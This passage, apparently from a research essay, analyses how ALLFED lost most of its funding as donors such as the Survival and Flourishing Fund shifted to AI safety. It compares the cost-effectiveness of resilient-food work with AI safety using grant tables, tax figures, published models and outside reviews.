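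The other organizations have to keep finding new money. ALLFED relied on one large grant-maker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and on small donations. LawAI has drawn on several grant-makers. One of them, the large American funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), gave the Legal Priorities Project $75,000 for its summer fellowship in law and AI. The Millennium Project finds sponsors for particular studies, including its work on AGI.

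The Existential Risk Observatory started with its founders' own money and has since taken small grants, including $44,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. At Barten's estimate of $20,000 per event, the $44,000 would pay for two of its debates at AI summits.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported four of the five, as well as ALTER in Israel. Most of the money it directs comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also sat on Glenn's AGI panel. The organizations work in different countries on different subjects, but a change in Tallinn's priorities can affect most of them in the same year.

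The table shows what the fund recommended for four of them. The totals for the first two rounds are sums of the listed grants, and a dash means the organization isn't on the list. The fund's list for the second half of 2023 also includes awards from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program with Tallinn as its largest funder (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Both awards in that row came from Lightspeed.

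| Round | All recipients | ALLFED | Legal Priorities Project | ALTER | Millennium Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | $9.5 million | $427,000 | $115,000 | – | – |
| First half of 2023 | $20.5 million | $1,159,000 | – | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $18.8 million | – | $302,900 | $339,900 | – |
| 2024 | $19.0 million | $113,000 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | $34.3 million | $30,000 | – | $82,000 | $15,950 |

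A group with a dash may not have applied, so the fund didn't necessarily turn it down. But ALLFED's share of the total clearly fell, from 5.6% in early 2023 to 0.6% in 2024 and 0.09% in 2025. The fund wasn't short of money in 2025, when it recommended far more than the $10–20 million it had planned.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Each round has its own panel of evaluators, called recommenders. For every application, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollars would do and how fast the value of additional dollars falls as the grant grows. An algorithm then distributes the recommenders' money in turns, following each person's priorities. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

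Suppose six recommenders each allocate $1 million. One thinks the first $300,000 for ALLFED would do more good than anything else on the list, and the other five would rather fund AI research. ALLFED gets $300,000, although a majority vote would have given it nothing. If that one person isn't on the next panel, ALLFED can lose all of that funding even if its work hasn't changed.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process deliberately favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody likes. This suits unusual work and probably helped ALLFED while it was lucky. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists ALLFED's grant as the sixth largest of 30, just ahead of the one to Redwood Research, a well-known AI safety laboratory.

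Later panels were less interested in ALLFED. In 2024 the fund had a main panel of six and two smaller ones, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the main panel recommended nothing for ALLFED. The Freedom Track recommended $65,000, and most of the rest of its recommended funding came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's views.

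In 2025 only the Freedom Track panel supported ALLFED. Its stated purpose is to prevent concentrations of authority and to support uses of AI that strengthen human freedom, so ALLFED's last supporters were people whose main assignment was AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also shows that ALLFED had already received a $40,000 "speculation grant", an advance that the fund pays before the panel finishes. The panel then recommended $30,000, less than the advance. Only two grants on the 2025 list were smaller, and one of them went to the Millennium Project.

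### How ALLFED lost its main donor

ALLFED's finances looked strong before the cut. ProPublica's *Allfed Institute* reproduces figures from its American tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $379,795 | $0 | $354,353 |
| 2023 | $2,534,220 | $860,831 | $2,044,783 |
| 2024 | $495,036 | $1,016,087 | $1,756,795 |

The zero for 2022 comes from bookkeeping, so it can't be compared with later income figures. ALLFED previously had a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds money for a project without charitable status of its own. Cause IQ's *Allfed Institute* gives ALLFED's explanation that it moved to the new, independent charity only at the end of 2022.

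The 2023 figure is unusually high. The fund's grants from late 2022 and early 2023 total $1,586,000. If ALLFED received both in 2023, they made up almost two-thirds of that year's contributions, which would fit Denkenberger's statement that the fund had supplied most of ALLFED's money for years.

In its 2023 appeal, ALLFED asked for money to expand, including $300,000 for about three people to study a collapse of electricity and industry, and $500,000 for about five more to study that collapse combined with a failure of world harvests. The most expensive item was a plan to convert a university's small paper plant to make sugar, at about $2.2 million over four years.

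At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less from the fund than it had expected, which Denkenberger attributed to the fund's shift toward AI safety. The fund's 2024 grant was $113,000, less than a tenth of the 2023 amount. Small donations couldn't make up the difference. Giving What We Can's *ALLFED* advertised a matching campaign that winter, which added 10% to each gift until it had raised $50,000, so the match was worth about $5,000. A separate British charity had no income in 2023 or 2024, according to its register entry, *ALLFED UK*.

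In 2025 Denkenberger launched an emergency appeal on the EA Forum for $800,000 over the year. It was ALLFED's first direct appeal there outside its yearly updates and the forum's annual fundraising week. He wrote that without new money, ALLFED would have to halve its budget and reduce its team in June.

His account of the funding situation doesn't mention the reserves. ALLFED held $1.76 million at the end of 2024, which would have lasted about 21 months at that year's rate of spending with no new income, until around September 2026. Donors may have given some of it for particular projects, and ALLFED's 2023 appeal said that earlier grants would pay for continued work on its large model of the food supply. A charity that keeps everyone on until the money is gone has to dismiss them all at once. So the cuts were probably prudent, but they were meant to make the reserves last. Donors reading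 an emergency appeal would have wanted to know that ALLFED wasn't about to go bankrupt.

Readers responded warmly, mostly with small gifts. The donations they reported in the comments totaled less than $7,000. Nearly all of that came from one person, who was considering giving more but first wanted to know why Open Philanthropy wasn't funding ALLFED. Small donors often assume that a professional grant-maker has studied a charity more closely than they can, so a refusal from a large funder can also cost the charity other people's donations.

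In November 2025 JuanGarcia wrote that ALLFED had halved its programs and team and put several food projects on hold. He gave no total for the emergency appeal, but it did not raise enough to prevent the cuts. JuanGarcia and colleagues add that ALLFED moved some people to other roles to limit the loss of talent. Many members of its team, which covered 28 countries that year, were volunteers. Denkenberger took no salary from the charity in any of the three years on file.

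JuanGarcia asked for about $400,000 to sustain the core team and the most important projects for a year, on top of what ALLFED expected from major funders. The projects he listed were much smaller than those ALLFED had proposed two years earlier. It now planned to research a war that destroys both harvests and industry with one person and $80,000, instead of five people and $500,000. In 2023 it had wanted $250,000 to develop a machine that makes plastic film for greenhouses. Now it asked for $30,000 so that students could continue adapting cars to generate electricity from wood gas.

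A few donors offered to match up to $20,000 in gifts, the largest match in ALLFED's history. Even if fully used, the match and the gifts it matched would total $40,000, a tenth of the target.

Research takes a year or more to appear, so the cuts hardly show in ALLFED's number of papers. It submitted 16 in 2024 and released 16 in 2025. The same delay makes it hard to judge ALLFED's position in 2026 from its publications. Blouin and colleagues published their crop experiment that year, but much of the work may predate the cuts. The latest tax filing on ProPublica is for 2024, so it doesn't show how much of the reserve is left.

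### The funders' side

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shifted much of its funding to AI, but not all of it. Its biggest grants in 2025 included $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and $1.6 million each for the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $220,000 for a project run through a charity called Less Death.

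Work on preparing for catastrophes in general did worse. In 2024 the fund recommended $424,000 for Global Shield, which presses governments to prepare for catastrophes of every kind, $171,000 for Good Ancestors Policy in Australia, and $53,000 for Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. None of the three is on its 2025 list.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. Besides the main panel and the two AI tracks, it added special rounds of $2–4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, to reach work that earlier rounds may have neglected. Neither nuclear war nor emergency food has a round of its own.

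The climate round accepts farming projects unrelated to AI, so ALLFED could have presented its work on simultaneous bad harvests. But a volcanic winter isn't an effect of climate change as the fund uses the term, and ALLFED's largest subject, nuclear winter, fits even less well. The fund expected to announce its main grants in September 2026 and its special-round grants by the end of November.

Open Philanthropy's position is known only from ALLFED's account. Denkenberger reported that several Open Philanthropy teams had discussed the appeal and concluded that there was currently no fit. They gave no direct reason. Open Philanthropy had never made a grant to ALLFED.

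One possible explanation, from JuanGarcia's post, is that many of ALLFED's projects are too specialized and cut across too many subjects to fit the usual budgets for AI, biology and climate. In a large grant-maker, each team usually has its own subject and budget. A plan to keep power stations running in a pandemic could belong to the biology team or, if there were one, an infrastructure team. This explanation is plausible, but the teams may simply have thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

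Much larger sums are now available for AI. According to a notice on the same forum page as ALLFED's 2023 appeal, Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, a group that develops people and organizations for AI safety. One year of that grant is about 60 times the $400,000 that ALLFED was seeking.

According to JuanGarcia, only two grant-makers linked to effective altruism still seemed to be active on nuclear risk in late 2025. They were Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs promise part of their wealth to charity, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview paid for ALLFED's project on American policy. JuanGarcia said other donors were busy with the gap in global health funding left by the closure of the American aid agency USAID.

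The Survival and Flourishing Fund's own lists support his claim that it had almost stopped paying for such work, although a group seeking money has an incentive to describe its field as deserted. Longview isn't fully separate from the fund, which gave it $522,000 in the 2024 round.

ALLFED has begun to look beyond this circle. In 2025 it adopted a gender equality plan, which many European funders require. Its list of partners now includes Breakthrough Energy, the clean-energy organization that Bill Gates founded, and Plant Health Australia, though it doesn't say which partners gave money. It could also sell its expertise, but in 2024 it earned only $2,100 from services, or 0.4% of its income.

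### What each kind of money does to an organization

An endowment gives the most independence. The Global Challenges Foundation could withhold most of its advertised prize money and drop uncontrollable AI from its risk report without losing any income. An organization that depended on donors interested in AI safety would have lost income by dropping AI. The foundation can also plan decades ahead, as long as its investments hold up. The disadvantage is that outsiders have no leverage over it. For example, no donor can refuse to renew a grant because the latest report doesn't identify the governments that used it. The foundation's focus will also probably stay close to its founder's interest in global governance.

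ALLFED's main grants left it almost as free while they lasted. The fund gave them as general support, which ALLFED could spend on any part of its work, so it could study seaweed farms or frozen water pipes without asking whether the donor cared about them. But it couldn't plan, because each new panel might ignore what the last one had liked. No single individual donor can ruin a charity, but many choose projects from a price list, so the program can end up as whatever attracted gifts.

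The loss of its main donor has changed ALLFED's fundraising arguments more than its research topics. Its 2023 appeal cited geopolitical tension as the reason for urgency. Both 2025 appeals stressed that AI could help attackers shut down power grids or design diseases that kill crops, and that it might make nuclear war more likely. These are reasonable concerns, and ALLFED was studying power failures long before donors turned to AI. Still, someone who read only the 2025 appeals would overestimate how closely its research is connected with AI.

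LawAI works on the subject its donors want to fund. Open Philanthropy's $75,000 grant to the Legal Priorities Project came from its program on risks from advanced AI and was specifically for the AI fellowship. With stipends of $10,000, it would pay for seven fellows, none of whom could work on pandemic law. The grants made the change of subject easier to afford, but they don't show that donors caused it. Lightspeed's $302,900 was general support and came after the project had announced the change. Donors may one day lose interest in AI policy, as they did in emergency food, and LawAI no longer has another subject to fall back on.

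When sponsors pay for particular studies, losing a sponsor ends a study, not the whole organization. But sponsors influence which subjects the Millennium Project studies next. One sponsor of its AGI study, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict rules on AI, which is relevant to interpreting the study's results. The $15,950 that Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025 is too small to have influenced the project's work.

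Small grants leave the Existential Risk Observatory free to say what it likes, and volunteers can keep it going between grants. But with so little money, it can produce only weak evidence. At $3 per response, a trial in which 5,000 people answered three times would cost $45,000, slightly more than the $44,000 grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if the organization raises money from others. He gives, for example, one or three dollars for each outside dollar. These pledges make up more than a quarter of that year's total. ALTER, for example, could keep the $60,000 it had received in advance but had to find other donors to claim the remaining $22,000.

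Matching pledges work best for organizations that already have other supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a well-known cause and a bestselling book, had a pledge of almost $1.4 million to claim. ALLFED had no pledge in that round. If the fund had offered it one of that size, ALLFED would have had to raise the matching money from the same donors who were moving to AI.

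## How the organizations divide attention between AI and other risks

The table sorts the smaller organizations into four groups by the role AI now has in their work, and gives each organization's stated reason for that choice.

| Place of AI | Organization | What it works on | Its own reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One risk among several | Global Challenges Foundation | Five risks, with AI covered only as a military tool | Calls the five today's most threatening risks but doesn't explain the choice |
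| One risk among several | Millennium Project | A UN campaign on AGI, alongside 15 global challenges | Licensing must be in place before companies release AGI |
| One risk among several | ORCG | AI law in Europe, food and biological risks in Latin America | Proposals have to fit each region's institutions |
| One risk among several | ALTER | Mainly AI standards, with some biosecurity | The war in Israel has put much of its biological work on hold |
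| A possible trigger of other disasters | ALLFED | Food, and basic needs without electricity | AI could help attackers shut down power grids or design crop diseases |
| In practice the sole subject | Existential Risk Observatory | Officially every extinction risk, in fact almost only AI | Toby Ord's estimate that AI is by far the largest risk |
| The result of a complete switch | LawAI | AI law only | AI is the highest-priority legal challenge, and rigorous research on it is scarce |

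Barten's reason is the size of the risk. LawAI gives the same reason but also considers how much a few more lawyers could add. ALLFED's reason concerns the causes of disasters. JuanGarcia wants several layers of defense against AI, including backup plans for when prevention fails. This is a sound reason to keep working on blackouts, because a plan for feeding a city without power is equally useful whether a solar storm or a hacker caused the blackout.

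Staff skills also limit the choice. A lawyer who has drafted rules for disease laboratories can learn to draft rules for AI developers, but an engineer who studies seaweed farms can't easily move to AI safety research. ALLFED's realistic alternative to working on food was therefore to shrink.

### Why the next dollar can matter more than the size of the risk

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, a hundredth of his figure for AI. That is a good reason for society to spend more on AI safety in total. But the effect of a donor's next $1,000 also depends on how much money each cause already has.

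Suppose the total good that a cause has done is *k* ln *F*, where *F* is the money spent on it so far in millions of dollars, ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* measures how much the cause can achieve. Every doubling of *F* adds the same benefit, 0.69*k*, so each further million does less good than the one before. The next million is worth about *k*/*F*.

Say AI safety has *k* = 100 and has received $3 billion, so *F* = 3,000. The next million dollars is worth 100/3,000, or about 0.033. Food resilience has received $30 million, a hundredth as much. Its next million is worth the same if its *k* is 1, because 1/30 is also about 0.033. With a *k* of 5, the next million would do five times as much good as in AI safety, and with a *k* of 0.2, a fifth as much.

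AI safety would still deserve far more money overall than food work. With *k* at 100 for AI safety and 1 for food, a donor who controlled both budgets would keep them at their current ratio of 100 to 1. ALLFED's researchers, such as Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, can therefore argue for more food money without disputing that AI is the bigger problem.

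If *k* were proportional to the size of the risk, Ord's figures would make food's *k* a hundredth of AI's. The next dollar would then do more good in food as long as food had received less than a hundredth as much money as AI. But *k* also depends on how well money can reduce the risk, which Ord's estimates don't cover.

The formula works poorly at low spending because *k*/*F* grows without limit as *F* approaches zero, which makes almost any unfunded cause look extremely cost-effective. The result for a small field therefore depends heavily on how much past spending one counts.

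### The model in ALLFED's papers

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this argument. Three of its four authors have ties to ALLFED. The paper measures benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential, so a plan that prevents the loss of a hundredth of that potential scores 1%.

They ran two versions. For the survey version, ALLFED sent questions to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk, and eight answered. Four were affiliated with ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. The estimates of long-term damage, and of how much of it a plan would prevent, came from the survey answers, and Denkenberger took the other figures from earlier studies. For the second version, Anders Sandberg, whose lecture had drawn Barten to the subject, chose the numbers. The table gives the averages.

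| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the US | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance per year of a sudden 10% fall in world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost after such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost after a 10% fall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war's long-term harm that the plan averts | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
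| Years the plan stays useful | 20 | about 75 |

With Sandberg's averages, a 0.5% chance of war per year gives 0.375 expected wars over 75 years. Each war would destroy 7% of humanity's potential, and the plan would save a fifth of that. The benefit is 0.375 × 0.07 × 0.2, or about 0.5% of humanity's potential.

Both versions assume that AGI threatens about 5% of humanity's potential, and that doubling AI safety work would avert 3% of that loss, or 0.16% of the potential. That work consists of about 500 researchers' careers, which cost $6 million each, or $3 billion in total. On these averages, a $40 million food plan does three times as much good as doubling AI safety work.

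The full simulation drew 32,000 combinations of inputs from wide ranges. AI safety does better in the simulation than in the averages, partly because the simulation assumes that each new researcher attracts others and includes cases where few people work on AI safety and one more matters a great deal. The table shows the good a dollar does in food as a multiple of the good it does in AI safety. "Confidence" is the share of simulated cases in which a dollar did more good in food.

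| Money for food | Survey version | Confidence | Sandberg's version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over the whole program | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The advantage gets smaller further down the table because returns fall as spending rises. The results for electricity and industry are weaker. Denkenberger and colleagues are only 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on the loss of electricity and industry would beat spending it on AI safety.

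These percentages overstate how certain the results are, because they account only for uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that nobody can predict civilization's long-run course, and that this uncertainty, which the model doesn't include, considerably reduces their overall confidence.

### What outside evaluators found

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, has posted three reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, gave the paper 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed that Sandberg is a friend, gave it 65. Anca Hanea, an expert on uncertainty, gave it 80. Janzwood and Hanea each said they were unqualified to judge part of the paper.

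Bates raised two objections that could reverse the result. He called it absurd on its face that about $86 million could avert some 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, especially since the figure seemed to omit the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying materials. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low. He also objected that the paper did not discount future benefits, which he thought most economics editors would reject.

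Bates also questioned whether returns diminish as spending grows. If inventing a food costs $86 million, there is no benefit until the last million is spent. The authors replied that early research is cheap and improves the odds of success, which seems right for planning and for comparing foods. But if Bates is right about factories and pilot plants, the relevant figures are the program averages of 20 and 10. If the program also costs ten times as much as the authors assumed, those averages fall to 2 and 1.

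Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food on the basis of this paper alone. The authors replied that they wanted to attract new investment to food, and had compared it with AI safety because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk.

JuanGarcia also cites an estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities that pilot projects for resilient foods would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point of existential risk they avert, with a 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The central figure met her team's looser standard of $500 million but not its stricter one of $100 million. Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours on the estimate, had no background in natural science, and called the result extremely rough.

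In their reply to Bates, Denkenberger and his co-authors gave a figure equivalent to about $2 million for the same reduction in risk, which is 130 times as cost-effective as Buhl's estimate. Most of the gap comes from a single judgment about how much harm a full-scale nuclear war would do. Buhl put the chance that such a war would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%. The survey version put the loss of potential at 1–90%, a measure that also includes lasting damage short of extinction, such as worse values or a greater chance of global tyranny.

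JuanGarcia quotes another skeptic, Nuño Sempere, who reviewed several longtermist organizations some years ago. Sempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates, including those of cost overruns and of how much good its work would do if governments used it. He still thought the case for having an organization in the area was fairly solid.

### Lives saved today

CEARCH has tested the case for food work without relying on the far future, by comparing it with GiveWell's recommended charities. Its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a pilot study of a resilient food would be 14 times as cost-effective as giving to one of those charities. But it also found a 53% chance that the pilot would do less good than the charity, because the estimate of 14 is an average that depends on a small chance of a very large benefit. Vasco Grilo, an independent analyst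 who has worked with ALLFED, commented that averaging the experts' probabilities for nuclear winter differently would cut the 14 to about 2.5.

The figure of 30 that JuanGarcia cites comes from CEARCH's later and larger study, *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, which is about lobbying governments. CEARCH estimates that a $1 million campaign would avert 6,000 deaths on average, or one for about $170. It also estimates a one in 400 chance each year of a loss of sunlight that cools the land by at least 1°C, mostly from volcanoes. The experts it asked gave two advocates working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a major policy change in one country.

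CEARCH disagrees with some of ALLFED's priorities. It would spend the next dollar on advocacy for open trade, rationing and diverting feed crops to people, and would put less into new foods. It later repeated its preference for common-sense policies over technology in a comment under a post by Barten. ALLFED replied to the study that advocacy needs research behind it, and that CEARCH had underestimated both the probability of nuclear war and the likely amount of soot.

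Grilo also reviewed this study and would lower its figure from 30 to about 4. He thinks experts overestimate the success of work in their own field, and that growing wealth will make the world less vulnerable sooner than CEARCH assumes. He checked the study's death rates against the 1815 eruption of Tambora. He calculates that CEARCH's approach implies the eruption would have killed about 2.6% of humanity, while he estimates that it killed around 0.2% of Europeans, even after allowing for unrecorded deaths.

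CEARCH answered that records from 1815 are poor and that few people then depended on imported food. The second point matters because most of the deaths in its mild scenarios come from an 18% chance that countries stop trading food. If governments kept trading, as they mostly have in recent shortages, the estimate would fall sharply. Grilo's figure of 4 is still favorable, although he believes that campaigns for the welfare of farmed chickens do about 500 times as much good.

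Denkenberger and colleagues made the same comparison for AI. They estimated that AI safety saves a life today for $16 to $12,000, a range that includes CEARCH's $170 and GiveWell's $900 to $7,000. A donor who cares only about people alive now therefore can't easily use these figures to rank AI safety against food planning.

### The case for putting AI first

People who put AI first can accept the formula and dispute its inputs. They argue, for example, that a food plan, like insurance, is more valuable the more years it covers, so it would be less valuable if AGI arrives soon. Denkenberger and colleagues concede in their paper that AGI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing far better technology for coping with failed harvests.

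They also think the risk is much greater than 5%. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI, defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, would exist by 2033.

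A third argument is that food plans don't help if AI itself kills people. Seaweed farms and grain stocks protect people against hunger, but a system that was more capable than people and wanted them out of the way could destroy the farms too. Money spent on preventing such a system protects people in that case and also reduces the chance of the AI-enabled cyberattacks and crop diseases that ALLFED now mentions in its appeals. On this view, food plans matter only if AI goes neither very well nor very badly, or if a disaster comes before AGI does.

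Those in-between cases aren't negligible. Many harmful uses of AI, such as an attack on power grids, would leave most people alive and still in control of their governments, and the number who survived would then depend on the food supply. The race to build AGI could itself raise the chance of war between nuclear powers. A famine could also affect how AGI is built. The survey for the 2022 paper listed the possibility that traumatized survivors would build worse values into AGI, so a food plan might do some of its good by preventing that.

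The survey is good evidence of what people in AI safety think, but not of how large the risk is, because the respondents were a self-selected group, like the audience at Harvard. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, then circulated memos advocating some of the priorities the survey asked about. By comparison, the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite gave a figure of 5%, about the same as in ALLFED's model.

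The survey's questions about money mostly concerned how to divide effort among AI risks. Respondents rated each area from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by people, such as a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned takeover, and the rest leaned toward less. The question asked about priorities "on the current margin", which some may have read as a larger budget for everything and others as a fixed budget to divide.

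The meeting's memos support ALLFED's argument more than the votes do. Most attendees agreed that AI safety lacks talented people more than money. If so, additional funding for AI safety has to wait until there are people able to use it, while ALLFED already has trained staff and several projects on hold.

### What would change the answer

Denkenberger and colleagues tested how far they would have to change their inputs before AI safety ranked above food. They had to set three inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges in the survey version and five in Sandberg's version, and on that basis they called the result robust. But they varied only the inputs for food, not those for AI. Bates added that the true value could lie outside their ranges.

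The table changes both sides of Sandberg's version. It starts from his ratio of 100 for the next dollar. The model multiplies most of its inputs, so halving one of the food inputs roughly halves the ratio.

| Change | Good done by the next dollar in food, relative to AI safety |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| AI threatens 25% of humanity's potential instead of 5% | about 20 |
| The food plan stays useful for 7 years instead of 75 | about 9 |
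| Food work has received $3 million so far instead of $1 million | about 33 |
| All three of these changes | about 0.7 |
| Chance of nuclear war is 0.1% a year instead of 0.5% | about 20 |
| Nuclear war destroys 1% of humanity's potential instead of 7% | about 14 |
| Doubling AI safety work averts 10% of the risk instead of 3% | about 30 |
| AI doubles the chance of nuclear war | 200 |
| AI safety has received $10 billion instead of $3 billion | about 330 |

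The 25% is the summit's median, and the seven years run from now to its median date for AGI. The paper put past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million, and ALLFED spent another $1.9 million in 2023 and 2024, according to its tax filings. The 0.1% is CEARCH's estimate for a war with at least 100 nuclear explosions that involves Russia, the United States or China. The 1% is within Buhl's range.

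No single change makes AI safety the better choice. But someone who shares the typical summit attendee's views has to make the first three changes together, which puts AI safety slightly ahead. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away and puts the risk at 5% would still favor food by a wide margin. The February survey suggests that many AI safety leaders share the typical attendee's views. A donor who holds those views and funds AI instead of food is being consistent, not simply overlooking ALLFED's argument.

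The survey version is harder to overturn because it already assumed that a food plan would stay useful for just 20 years. The same three changes lower its ratio only from 400 to about 10. But it relies on eight people's belief that a 10% fall in food production would take away 13% of humanity's entire future, more than 400 times Sandberg's figure. Replacing their estimates of the damage from war and food shortfalls with Sandberg's lowers the ratio to just under 1.

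Grilo goes further, calling the extinction risk from these food shocks "astronomically low" in a 2024 update, *More global warming might be good to mitigate the food shocks*. If that is right, and if survivors would eventually rebuild, there is almost no case for spending money meant for humanity's long-term future on food planning. Food planning would then have to compete with other ways of saving people alive today. Grilo estimates that it is 4 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, while CEARCH estimates 30 times.
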